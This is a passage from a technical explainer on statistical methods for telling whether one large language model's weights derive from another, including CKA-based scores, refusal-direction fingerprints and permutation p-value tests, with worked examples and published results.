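We first subtract each neuron's mean over the three texts. Model A's means are 3 and 2, which leaves (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0). Model B's means are 3, 2 and 2, which leaves (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, −1).

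We then compare every pair of texts within each model, by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding the products. For texts 1 and 3 in model A, this gives 1×(−2) + (−1)×0 = −2. Each model ends up with a table of three rows and three columns:

| | A: text 1 | A: text 2 | A: text 3 | B: text 1 | B: text 2 | B: text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
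| Text 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Text 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Text 3 differs most from the others in both models. To measure how well the tables agree, we multiply each entry in A's table by the matching entry in B's and add up the nine products, which gives 56. The squared entries add up to 40 for A and 82 for B, and we divide 56 by √(40 × 82), or about 57.3. The result, 0.98, is the linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) of the two models.

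In general, let X be the first model's activations after subtracting the means, with a row for each text and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the second model. The two tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Because we add up the products over all neurons, we don't have to match neurons between the models, and the two tables are the same size even if the models have different widths. Reordering a model's neurons only changes the order in which we add the products. If we double all of model A's activations, every entry in its table becomes four times as large, but so do the top and bottom of the fraction, so CKA stays the same. Unlike the correlations between neurons, CKA also stays the same under a rotation, which mixes neurons while preserving all lengths and angles.

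Stretching a single neuron does change CKA. Multiplying only the activations of model A's second neuron by ten lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.14, because the difference between texts 1 and 2 now far outweighs everything else in A's table.

A low score is also hard to get with few texts. If we swap model B's activations for text 1 with those for text 3, the odd one out is a different text in each model, but the score is still 0.56.

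### REEF and Llama 2

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fingerprinting method based on this score. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, and later fingerprinting papers usually compare their methods with REEF.

A simpler method than CKA is to train a classifier on Llama 2-7B's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then apply it to the activations of other models. The classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time on models derived from Llama 2 and about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on unrelated ones. But it needs a fixed number of neurons in a fixed order, so pruning or reordering the copy's neurons would defeat it. CKA can compare models whose neurons differ in number or order.

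REEF gives both models 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and computes CKA from the activations. With Llama 2-7B as the reference, Zhang and colleagues tested derived models such as its chat version and CodeLlama, and unrelated ones such as Mistral-7B, Baichuan2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The derived models scored 0.9585 on average and the unrelated ones 0.2361. Layer 18 alone gave 0.9973 and 0.2223, so they used only that layer for most of their later tests. In those tests, scores stayed high after heavy fine-tuning and reordering. Scores were also low for OpenLLaMA and Amber.

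### Unrelated models with high scores

Liu and colleagues compared CKA with their Functional Network Fingerprint and found that the two methods gave very different results. CKA gave a similarity of 0.907 for ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B, and 0.857 for Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B. ChatGLM2 scored lower with its successor, ChatGLM3 (0.748), than with Llama 3. Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same with Llama 3-8B (0.794) as with Qwen1.5-7B (0.796).

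A larger comparison supports Liu and colleagues' result, although both papers introduce methods that compete with REEF. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tested REEF on 56 models from seven families, using the base and instruction-following versions of each family as references. The average score was 0.889 for the 98 related pairs and 0.728 for the 672 unrelated pairs. Every unrelated pair reached the usual cut-off of 0.5, so REEF would have wrongly identified all of them as copies.

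### Looking for the cause

A high score may be partly due to the number of texts. In a model with thousands of neurons, random activations for two different texts are almost at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries of the table are small compared with the diagonal entries, which compare each text with itself. Any two tables with such large diagonal entries look alike. With n texts and d neurons, a diagonal entry is about d and an off-diagonal one about √d in size. The products of matching entries therefore add up to about nd², and the squared entries in each table to about nd² + n²d, so the expected score for pure noise is roughly d/(d + n). For 200 texts and 8,192 neurons, that is 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports the same figure from a simulation with random numbers, and 0.001 after a standard correction that leaves out the diagonal.

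This bias is large in theory but explains little of the disagreement. When the same paper applied the correction to REEF on 14 real models, the average score for unrelated pairs fell only from 0.718 to 0.646. The average for related pairs also fell, from 0.843 to 0.801, and the two groups still overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored lower with its own instruction-following version (0.674) than with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), although these two models may not be fully unrelated because both come from Alibaba.

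The texts and the layer do not explain it either, at least for this comparison, which used 200 TruthfulQA samples and layer 18, as REEF does. The texts do have some effect. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.8 between derived and unrelated models on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Layer 18 is also somewhat arbitrary, since it is past the middle of Llama 2-7B's 32 layers but well before the middle of a 48-layer model such as Qwen2.5-14B. However, REEF's average over many layers was almost the same as its score at layer 18.

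The choice of reference model looks like a better explanation. REEF's main figures all come from comparisons with Llama 2-7B, which was not among the seven families in the larger comparison. When Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, they also got low scores for models not derived from it. Its chat version scored 0.367 with Amber and 0.416 with OpenLLaMA, compared with 0.740 to 0.998 with four models derived from Llama 2. So the same group found that CKA worked well for Llama 2 and badly for Qwen and ChatGLM.

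The formula for noise offers a clue to why Llama 2 is different. Llama 2-7B has 4,096 neurons per layer, so if its activations and those of an unrelated model were spread evenly over that many directions, 200 texts would give a score of about 0.95 by chance. The uncorrected formula can give a score of 0.22 only if a few directions dominate the activations of at least one of the two models, as the stretched neuron did in the example above. Large language models often have a few hidden units with values far above the rest, sometimes only at particular tokens such as a full stop. If Llama 2 has units like this at the last token of some texts but not others, they could lower its score with any unrelated model. Its descendants would inherit these units and still score close to 1 with it.

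None of these papers reports a test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also found low similarity between InternLM-7B and InternLM2-7B, which suggests that the explanation can't be specific to Llama 2. With little compute, an examiner could test it directly by comparing Llama 2 with the seven other families, then repeating the comparison after scaling every neuron to the same variance or removing the strongest few directions. If Llama 2's scores with unrelated models then rose to about 0.7, REEF's original success would have come from a peculiarity of its reference model.

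CKA needs a separate null distribution for each reference model, because a score of 0.8 would be unusual for Llama 2 but ordinary for Qwen2.5.

### Attention changes on edited prompts

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses CKA, but computes it from differences in attention between paired prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in one word, such as a sentence stating that parallel lines "never" intersect and the same sentence with "always". For each prompt, each attention head produces a table of weights showing how much every token draws on earlier tokens. AttnDiff subtracts one prompt's table from the other's to isolate the effect of the changed word.

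The method then reduces each difference table to its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt pair yields 3,072 numbers. The standard set has 60 pairs on subjects from medicine to computer code, and CKA compares the two models' 60-by-60 tables.

With Llama 2-7B as the reference, 11 derived models averaged 0.994 and eight unrelated models averaged 0.165. The subtraction seems to matter a great deal. Without it, when the comparison used only the original prompts' attention tables, the averages were 0.882 and 0.373. Llemma, a Llama 2 descendant, scored 0.986 with the subtraction but 0.290 without it, which was lower than six of the eight unrelated models.

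A larger test used 36 derived and 33 unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.25, AttnDiff identified all the derived models, but its reported precision of 0.818 implies that it also matched eight unrelated ones. At 0.90, it matched no unrelated models but missed eight derived ones. REEF did almost as well in this test. The chance that a randomly chosen derived model would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one was 98.8 per cent for AttnDiff and 98.7 per cent for REEF, and no unrelated model reached 0.5 on REEF.

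AttnDiff's results depend on the reference models in much the same way as REEF's:

| Reference models | Measure | Derived | Unrelated | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | REEF | 0.959 | 0.236 | Zhang and colleagues (REEF) |
| Llama 2-7B chat | CKA | 0.740 to 0.998 | 0.367 to 0.416 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 2-7B | AttnDiff | 0.994 | 0.165 | Zhang and colleagues (AttnDiff) |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM2-6B | CKA | 0.923 (one pair) | 0.684 to 0.907 | Liu and colleagues |
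| Seven families without Llama 2 | REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* |
| Seven families without Llama 2 | AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* |

In the last of these comparisons, about 480 of the 672 unrelated pairs reached 0.5 on AttnDiff. The researchers made their own prompt pairs for AttnDiff, which may account for part of the change. Large hidden units can't fully explain these scores, since AttnDiff works from attention tables, but a few heads that react unusually strongly to the changed word could dominate its score in a similar way. The bias from small samples could also be larger than REEF's, because there were only 60 prompt pairs. Zhang and colleagues found high scores between unrelated models when they used 15 pairs or fewer, but they did not apply the correction that removes this bias.

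The published figures are also less independent of one another than they look. The AttnDiff paper's REEF scores for six fine-tuned Llama 2 models match the original scores to four decimal places, as do Liu and colleagues' CKA scores for a merged model and its three parents. This suggests that the researchers copied the figures or ran identical code.

AttnDiff needs access to the model's attention weights. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that needs only the probability of every possible next token, which a few services might disclose. Gemma 2-2B scored 0.822 with a related model and 0.584 with an unrelated one. Two comparisons are far too few to set a cut-off, and the original code for this pilot is no longer available.

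### Change from layer to layer

If unrelated models arrange texts in similar ways, they may still differ in how they get there. The trajectory fingerprint, or TrFP, from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* follows the last token's activations through the model and takes three measurements at each layer:

1. the size of the layer's change to the activations, divided by the size of the activations it received;
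2. the difference between that ratio and the previous layer's ratio;
3. the distance between the current activations and those the text started with.

Suppose a model with two neurons starts from (3, 4), reaches (6, 8) after the first layer and (0, 8) after the second. The first layer changes the activations by (3, 4), which has the same length as its input, 5, so the ratio is 1. The second layer changes them by (−6, 0), which has length 6, while its input has length 10, so the ratio is 0.6. The second measurement is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The final activations differ from the starting ones by (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the third measurement is 5. As with CKA, reordering the neurons has no effect, because lengths and distances don't depend on their order.

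All models might make large changes in some layers and small ones in others. TrFP therefore subtracts each layer's average over the texts, leaving only each text's difference from that average. It then compares the three measurements between the two models by cosine similarity, text by text and layer by layer, and averages the results. If one model has more layers than the other, TrFP matches layers by relative depth.

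The experiment used 200 texts from ToxiGen and the same 56 models as the test of REEF. Related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a cut-off of 0.5 classified all 770 pairs correctly. The related average is about the same as REEF's, so the improvement comes from the unrelated pairs, whose average is far lower than with CKA.

The 672 unrelated pairs are weaker evidence than 672 independent pairs would be, because they come from only seven families, which form 21 pairs of families. If the actual rate of false matches were 13 per cent, 21 independent pairs would still contain no false match about one time in twenty. TrFP did separate Qwen2.5-7B from Qwen2.5-14B, which is encouraging because CKA scored that pair at 0.798 even after correction. The sample did not include two models trained on the same data from different seeds.

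An average of 0.248 is also higher than expected, since measurements with nothing in common should average close to zero. The texts are the most likely cause. An unusually long or oddly punctuated text may produce larger changes than usual in any model, and subtracting each layer's average doesn't remove this effect. In a check on five datasets, the score varied with the kind of text, but Qwen2.5-14B's instruction-following version scored well above the six unrelated models on all five. Scores also fluctuated with 10 or 20 texts and stabilized at around 100 to 200.

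### The direction of refusal

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and these models' activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless prompts. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses this difference as a fingerprint. At each layer, the method averages the last token's activations over a set of harmful prompts, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and scales the result to length 1. Averaging the results over the middle layers gives the model's fingerprint, a list with one number per hidden unit. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their fingerprints.

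They tested seven base models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3.1-70B, against popular derivatives from the model-sharing site Hugging Face:

| Change to the base model | Cosine with the base model |
|---|---|
| Compression to lower numerical precision | 0.966 to 0.993 |
| Small trained add-on | 0.795 to 0.961 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.681 to 0.934 |
| Merging | 0.669 to 0.785 |

Eight independently trained models scored close to zero with one another, averaging below 0.01 in either direction. Two derivatives whose refusal training had been deliberately broken still scored about 0.5. The gap between derived and unrelated models is wider than in any of the CKA results, and Xu and Sheng suggest a cut-off of 0.2. Pruning is a weak point, though, as a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1-8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 with five other descendants.

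In a further test, the method picked the right family out of six for all 76 derived models. But as in the brain studies, the right answer was always among the candidates. The cosine also requires lists of equal length, so differences in width alone would rule out many of the wrong families. In a similar test with 48 derived models, REEF also chose the right family every time. High scores between unrelated models matter little in such tests as long as the true ancestor scores higher.

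The scores near zero probably have little to do with refusal. The cosine compares hidden units position by position, and separately trained models have their units in different orders. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.01 or 0.02, so two independent models could refuse exactly the same requests and still score near zero. A clearly positive score is therefore good evidence of inherited weights, better than a high CKA. But reordering a copy's units would also lower its score to about zero, unless the examiner matched the units first.

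## Matching hidden units and calculating the chance of a false match

The order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary, so an examiner can calculate how often independent models would agree on it by chance. Zhu and colleagues use this to attach a p-value to each comparison. The p-value is the probability that two independent models would agree at least as well as the two under examination. For most other similarity scores, an examiner can only get a null distribution by measuring many pairs of independent models.

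### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the weights of the two models are statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. They treat the training text, its order and every other choice as part of a fixed procedure that turns starting weights into trained ones. Under this definition, models with separate random starts are independent however similar their training, so the examiner doesn't have to estimate how much similarity shared training would produce.

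### Shuffling the reference model

When a developer initialises a layer, each unit gets random weights, and units 1 and 2 were just as likely to get each other's. Training treats all units alike, so exchanging their initial weights would have led to the same trained model with the two units swapped. The same is true of any other reordering, so the developer was just as likely to end up with any given shuffled copy of the reference model as with the reference model itself.

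If the suspect model is independent, it should agree with the real reference model no better than with the shuffled copies. The simplest version of the test works like this:

1. Measure how close the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the reference model's hidden units without changing its outputs, and measure again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 99 shuffled copies.
4. Rank the real measurement among all 100.

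If the real reference model is closer to the suspect than any of the 99 copies is, the p-value is 1/100. When the suspect is independent of the reference model, the reference model is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so a cut-off of 0.01 wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent suspects.

Earlier researchers dismissed the distance between weights as evidence because a derived model can be further from its ancestor than an independent model is. The shuffled copies seem to solve this by giving each pair of models its own scale for judging distance. However, the examiner would need 9,999 copies to reach a p-value of 1 in 10,000, and each copy requires another pass over billions of weights.

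### From matched units to a p-value

Zhu and colleagues found a version that needs less computation. Within a layer, they compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, using either the units' incoming weights or their activations on the same inputs. An algorithm then pairs the units one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the suspect is a copy with its units in their original order, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

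For example, units 1 to 5 of a small reference layer might pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the suspect. Spearman's correlation measures how close this is to perfect order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / h(h² − 1)

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five units can be ordered in 120 ways, all equally likely if the models are independent. Only the perfect order and the four orders that swap two neighbours give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

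A real layer has too many orderings to count, so the test converts r into t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and gets the p-value from a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. This approximation is poor for five units, where it gives 0.02 instead of 0.04, but good for thousands. With 10,000 units, a correlation of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. The evidence can therefore remain very strong even after long further training has disturbed most of the matches.

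The units of one layer can change places without affecting the order in any other layer, so each layer provides a separate test. Fisher's method combines the results by calculating

X = −2 Σ ln p

over all L layers. If the models are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Three layers with p-values of 0.1 each, for instance, give X = 13.8 and a combined p-value of 0.03.

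### What makes the p-value exact

The calculation assumes two things about how the developer made the reference model. First, the random initialisation must not favour any position, and the standard methods meet this condition. Second, training must treat all units alike, as plain gradient descent and Adam do. A learning rate that depended on a unit's position would violate this second assumption. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, needs a slightly more general proof, which Zhu and colleagues provide.

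Neither assumption has to hold for the suspect model. This is useful in a dispute because owners know how they trained their own model and don't have to trust what the suspect model's developer says about its training.

The assumptions would fail if the reference model's developer had sorted each layer's units by size before release. If the suspect's developer had independently done the same, similar units could be in similar positions in both models, and the test could produce a match between models with no common origin. An examiner should therefore ask what was done to the reference model after training as well as during it.

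These assumptions control only the rate of false matches. A copier who reorders the units will escape this version of the test, which also requires both models to have the same architecture.

### Results for 21 models and Miqu-70B

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to the models' documentation, 69 pairs are related and 141 are independent. The tests detected all 69 related pairs, and the p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B.

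| Model | Relation to Llama 2-7B | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
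| Orca-2-7B | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The test separates the two versions of Vicuna, which have different ancestors despite their shared name. However, the detection rate mostly reflects performance on one model family. Twelve of the 21 models belong to the Llama 2 family, and they account for 66 of the 69 related pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the larger Llama 2-70B with three other models of the same architecture, matching hidden units by their weights. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu-70B, the model that leaked from Mistral, 0.57 for Llama 3.1-70B, and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B. Mistral's chief executive had already confirmed the leak, but the test established from the weights alone that Miqu is related to Llama 2. The other two models serve as controls because they share Miqu's architecture but don't match Llama 2.

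The hardest control was a pair of 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture. Zhu and colleagues trained both on the same dataset, but from separate random initializations and with the text in a different order. They compared the models at four points, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens of training. The p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 when they matched units by weights, and from 0.12 to 0.48 when they matched them by activations. Similarity scores tend to fail on pairs like this, but the test did not falsely identify the models as related.

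### Matching the units twice

To handle copiers who reorder the units, Zhu and colleagues use a detail of modern MLPs. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection. The layer computes one number from each, applies a nonlinear function to the gate's number, and multiplies the two together. A copier who reorders the gates must therefore reorder the up-projections in the same way, or the model will multiply the wrong numbers together.

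The robust test matches the units by their gate activations, then matches them again from scratch by their up-projection activations. The examiner now checks whether the two matchings agree with each other, instead of whether either follows the original order.

Suppose someone who copied a model has shuffled five units, so that the gates of the original's units 1 to 5 match those of the suspect's units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The correlation between this matching and the original order is only 0.3. But the up-projections should match in the same shuffled order, which makes the correlation between the two matchings 1. If the models are independent, the gate and up-projection matchings should be haphazard and unrelated to each other.

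On the same 210 pairs, the robust test gave values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for every related pair and roughly evenly spread values for the 141 independent pairs. It also detected a copy of Llama 2-7B whose internal coordinates Zhu and colleagues had rotated without changing its outputs. The test that relies on the original order gave 0.52 for that copy using weights and 0.32 using activations, as it would for independent models.

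The test can also compare models without gates, such as GPT-2. The examiner trains a small gated network to imitate one MLP from each model, then compares the two imitations. This gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, but 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT, which are independent. Surprisingly, the imitations preserve enough of the original units for this to work, and Zhu and colleagues don't have a theory of why.

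### Why the robust value only behaves like a p-value

The order of the units in a trained model is random because the starting weights were random, which is enough to prove that the first test is exact. No similar proof guarantees that the gate matching and the up-projection matching will be unrelated in independent models, because a unit's gate and up-projection are trained together. If two independent models each develop a unit that responds to commas, both matchings may pair those two units.

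Even a few such units could cause a false match. Suppose that in a layer of 10,000 units, 100 pair up the same way in both matchings and the rest pair at random. The correlation between the matchings is then about 0.01, and the layer's p-value is about 0.16, which is not significant on its own. But if the same happens in all 32 layers, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 1 in 20,000, and the examiner would wrongly report a match.

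The 141 independent pairs show no sign of this, but they come from only six base models, which form 15 pairs, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. They are enough to support a cut-off such as 0.05, but they can't establish that a value of 10⁻¹⁰ turns up once in ten billion comparisons.

The two OLMo models give a small reason for concern, because the robust value fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and then 0.03 as their training went on. This could easily be chance, since a value that low comes up about once in 37 tries and there were four. But training on shared text might also be making the units more alike. The comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2 trillion used for Llama 2. Continuing it with fully trained models would be the most informative extension of this work.

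The derived models score so far below any independent pair that exact calibration hardly matters for them, but it would matter for a borderline value such as 0.001.

### Finding which layers match

The robust test can also compare individual layers, including layers of different widths. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.2-3B, its pruned descendant, has 28, which makes 896 possible pairs. At Zhu and colleagues' p-value cut-off of 0.0001, we would expect about 0.09 false matches among them. Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched a layer of the larger one, in the same order.

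The matching also showed which hidden units Meta had kept. Meta cut each layer from 14,336 units to 8,192, and the units it kept in the first layer were spread throughout the original layer instead of coming from one end.

The result for Llama 3.2-1B is less complete, with matches for 13 of its 16 layers. The test still does better here than *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), which compares models by weights alone. *Spanner* reports a distance of 1.565 between Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.1-8B, almost the 1.571 expected for unrelated models. Ritch attributes this to the long distillation that followed the pruning. But his method can compare models with different tokenizers, and he lists the test of Zhu and colleagues as unable to do so.

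Layer-by-layer results are often more informative than the combined p-value, because a single copied layer can make the combined value tiny. In the first layer of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which contains parts of Mistral-7B, the attention query weights matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the p-values for the MLP's gate and up projections were 0.52 and 0.72.

### Testing for traces of the random seed

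In SeedPrints, Tong and colleagues calculate a p-value differently, using tendencies that a model inherits from its random seed. They feed both models the same sequences of random numbers in place of text and find the output coordinates with the lowest average values in each model. For each coordinate that is among the lowest in both, they measure how closely its values in the two models correlate across the inputs. They then test whether these correlations are higher than those between two tables of pure noise, with a p-value cut-off of 0.01.

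Three features of this procedure make its p-values less reliable than those from matched units. First, it uses pure noise to represent independent models, and real models may differ from noise. Tong and colleagues compared a model with an unrelated one that they had further trained on children's stories, and got a p-value of 1.000. If noise represented independent models well, a value that close to 1 would be as rare as one equally close to 0, so noise was evidently a poor description of this pair. The error was harmless here because it made a match look less likely, but with another pair it might make a false match look more likely.

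Second, the statistical test treats the coordinates as independent observations, but in a real model they tend to be correlated. This can make the result look more certain than it is.

Third, each published value is the average of ten p-values, which is not itself a p-value. Doubling the average gives a safe upper limit. With this correction, the comparisons based on the models' final hidden states would still link all four trained models to their own starting weights, but some comparisons based on output scores would narrowly miss the cut-off.

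The p-values also say little about how closely two models are related:

| Descendant of Llama 2-7B | Tokens of further training | SeedPrints p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Meditron-7B | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.002 |

The finance model had by far the least further training, yet its p-value is much larger than WizardMath's. Tong and colleagues warn against interpreting such differences, because p-values below about 10⁻²⁰ reflect numerical and sampling noise.

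Despite these weaknesses, SeedPrints did well on a 58-model benchmark that Shao and colleagues built. It had a 99.2 per cent chance of ranking a derived model above an independent one, compared with 91.4 per cent for REEF. REEF's figure fell to 75 per cent when the reference was the base version of Llama 2-7B, although its most impressive published results also used Llama 2 as the reference.

### Designing for false accusation as the worst error

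In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that compares small samples of two models' weights. They consider a false accusation a worse error than a missed copy, and chose the tool's settings accordingly.

The tool combines four similarity measures into an estimated probability that the models are related. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and reports suggestive but not conclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90. If it can't compute one of the measures, for example because the models have different shapes, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence for a match. It also prints the range of scores for unrelated models next to each result. Bin Adil and Aamir added this range after a 2025 dispute over whether Huawei had derived a Pangu model from Qwen2.5-14B. People argued for days about a correlation of 0.927, until someone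 showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose developers had documented the parent models. All 13 derived models scored at least 0.94 with their true parents. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66. That score is in the inconclusive range, which the paper describes as empty in its data.

Finding no false matches in 107 pairs is encouraging, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as 2.8 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir advise readers to trust the tool's rankings and verdicts more than its exact probabilities, because they calibrated the probabilities on artificial models.

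The tool's probabilities also call for caution because they depend on how common related pairs are. A p-value is the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if the models are independent, whereas the tool estimates the chance that the models are related given the evidence. Suppose half the pairs used for calibration were related. An output of 0.90 then means that the evidence is nine times as likely for related pairs as for unrelated ones. If only one in 1,000 of the pairs that an examiner compares is related, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9 per cent that the models are related.

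### Screening a library and testing one suspect

With any test, the expected number of false matches grows with the number of models an examiner searches. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models in November 2026. If an examiner compares all of them with one reference model, using a test with a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, about 44 independent models will match by chance.

How much the false matches matter depends on the number of real descendants. Suppose the reference is a secret model and five of the listed models are stolen copies. Even if the test finds all five, about 49 models will match, and only about one match in ten will be right. By contrast, developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. In a search for Qwen's descendants, 44 false matches would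 be a tiny share of the total.

The figure of 44 is also only an average. Models on the site come in large families with shared weights, so if one base model matches by chance, many of its descendants will probably match too. Most searches would then produce far fewer than 44 false matches, and a few would produce thousands. Checking the matches against the models' documentation would help, but more than 60 per cent of models on the site have no documented parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite.

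A match with the same p-value is much more likely to be right when the test is run on a single named model that was already under suspicion than in the search for five stolen copies. Suppose that other evidence, such as a leak or an unexplained jump in quality, gives a one in ten chance that the suspect is a copy. In 100,000 such cases there would be 10,000 copies and 90,000 independent models. If the test misses no copies, it would match all 10,000 of them and nine of the independent models, so more than 99.9 per cent of the matches would be right.

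The examiner can compensate for a larger search by using a stricter p-value cut-off. To keep the chance of even one false match in 441,895 comparisons below 1 per cent, the cut-off has to be about 2 in 100 million. The test that relies on the original order of the units can easily produce p-values that small, but only for models with the same architecture as the reference. The robust test covers more models, but nobody has checked its calibration for such small p-values.

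False matches add up quickly when any model could be descended from any other, because every pair has to be compared. Ritch estimates that his method can compare 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each with one another in about 17 hours for $30, not counting downloads. That is 499,500 pairs, so a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 50 false matches.

A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ covers only the risk of chance agreement. The examiner's conclusion is far more likely to be wrong because of an ordinary mistake. For example, one published benchmark lists an Nvidia reasoning model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but Ritch's method found no relation, and the model's own documentation names a different parent. An examiner who downloads the wrong file can also get an extremely small p-value for the wrong pair of models. Repeating the test from fresh downloads would reduce the risk of error more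 than a smaller p-value would.

### What a rejection leaves open

A very small p-value rules out that two models were trained from separate random initializations, but it doesn't show which model came first or whether both derive from a third. In Zhu and colleagues' data, about 55 of the 69 related pairs are two descendants of Llama 2, and in most of these neither model derives from the other. They acknowledge that their tests can't tell these cases apart.

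The tests also don't measure how many intermediate models separate two related models. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama, but its p-value with Llama 2 is just as small as CodeLlama's. The p-value therefore can't establish whether Llemma's developers used Llama 2 directly.

In Miqu's case, dates and public statements show which model came first. Miqu appeared months after Meta published Llama 2, and Mistral acknowledged that Miqu was its model. Without such facts, an examiner who finds that two models are related needs another way to work out the order.

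## Comparing the weights directly and working out which model came first

An examiner who can record a model's activations usually has its weights too, because running the model requires them. The weights and the input text determine the activations, so the activations can't contain any trace of ancestry that the weights lack. Comparing weights also means the examiner doesn't have to choose texts, a choice that considerably changed the scores of several activation methods. Comparing weights is difficult, though, because very different sets of weights can produce the same outputs.

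### Multiplying away the order of the units

The simplest comparison is to write each model's weights as one long list and take the cosine between the two lists. This works for ordinary fine-tuning but fails if someone reorders the hidden units. In the earlier example MLP, unit A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 4, while unit B has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 10. The incoming weights form the list (1, 2, 1, −1). If a copier stores B first, the outputs stay the same but the list becomes (1, −1, 1, 2). The squared entries of each list add up to 7 and the products of matching entries add up to −2, so the cosine is −2/7, or about −0.29.

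The examiner can instead multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add up the results. This gives 4×(1, 2) + 10×(1, −1) = (14, −2), whichever unit comes first. In general, a reordering P turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂P⁻¹, so the product is still W₂P⁻¹PW₁ = W₂W₁. Doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the product either. The product can serve as a fingerprint even though it leaves out the nonlinear function and so doesn't describe what the MLP computes.

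*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) builds a lineage score from these products. In a language model, each product is a square table whose diagonal entries tend to share a value after training, even in independent models. The method therefore subtracts the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry. For example, a table with rows (−5, 1) and (2, −3) has an average diagonal entry of −4, so the remainder has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The score is the cosine between the two models' remainders at each layer, averaged across layers. In tests on small GPT-2-style models, the subtraction cut the similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

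With Llama 2-7B as the reference, the chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape scored no more than 0.0004 in either direction.

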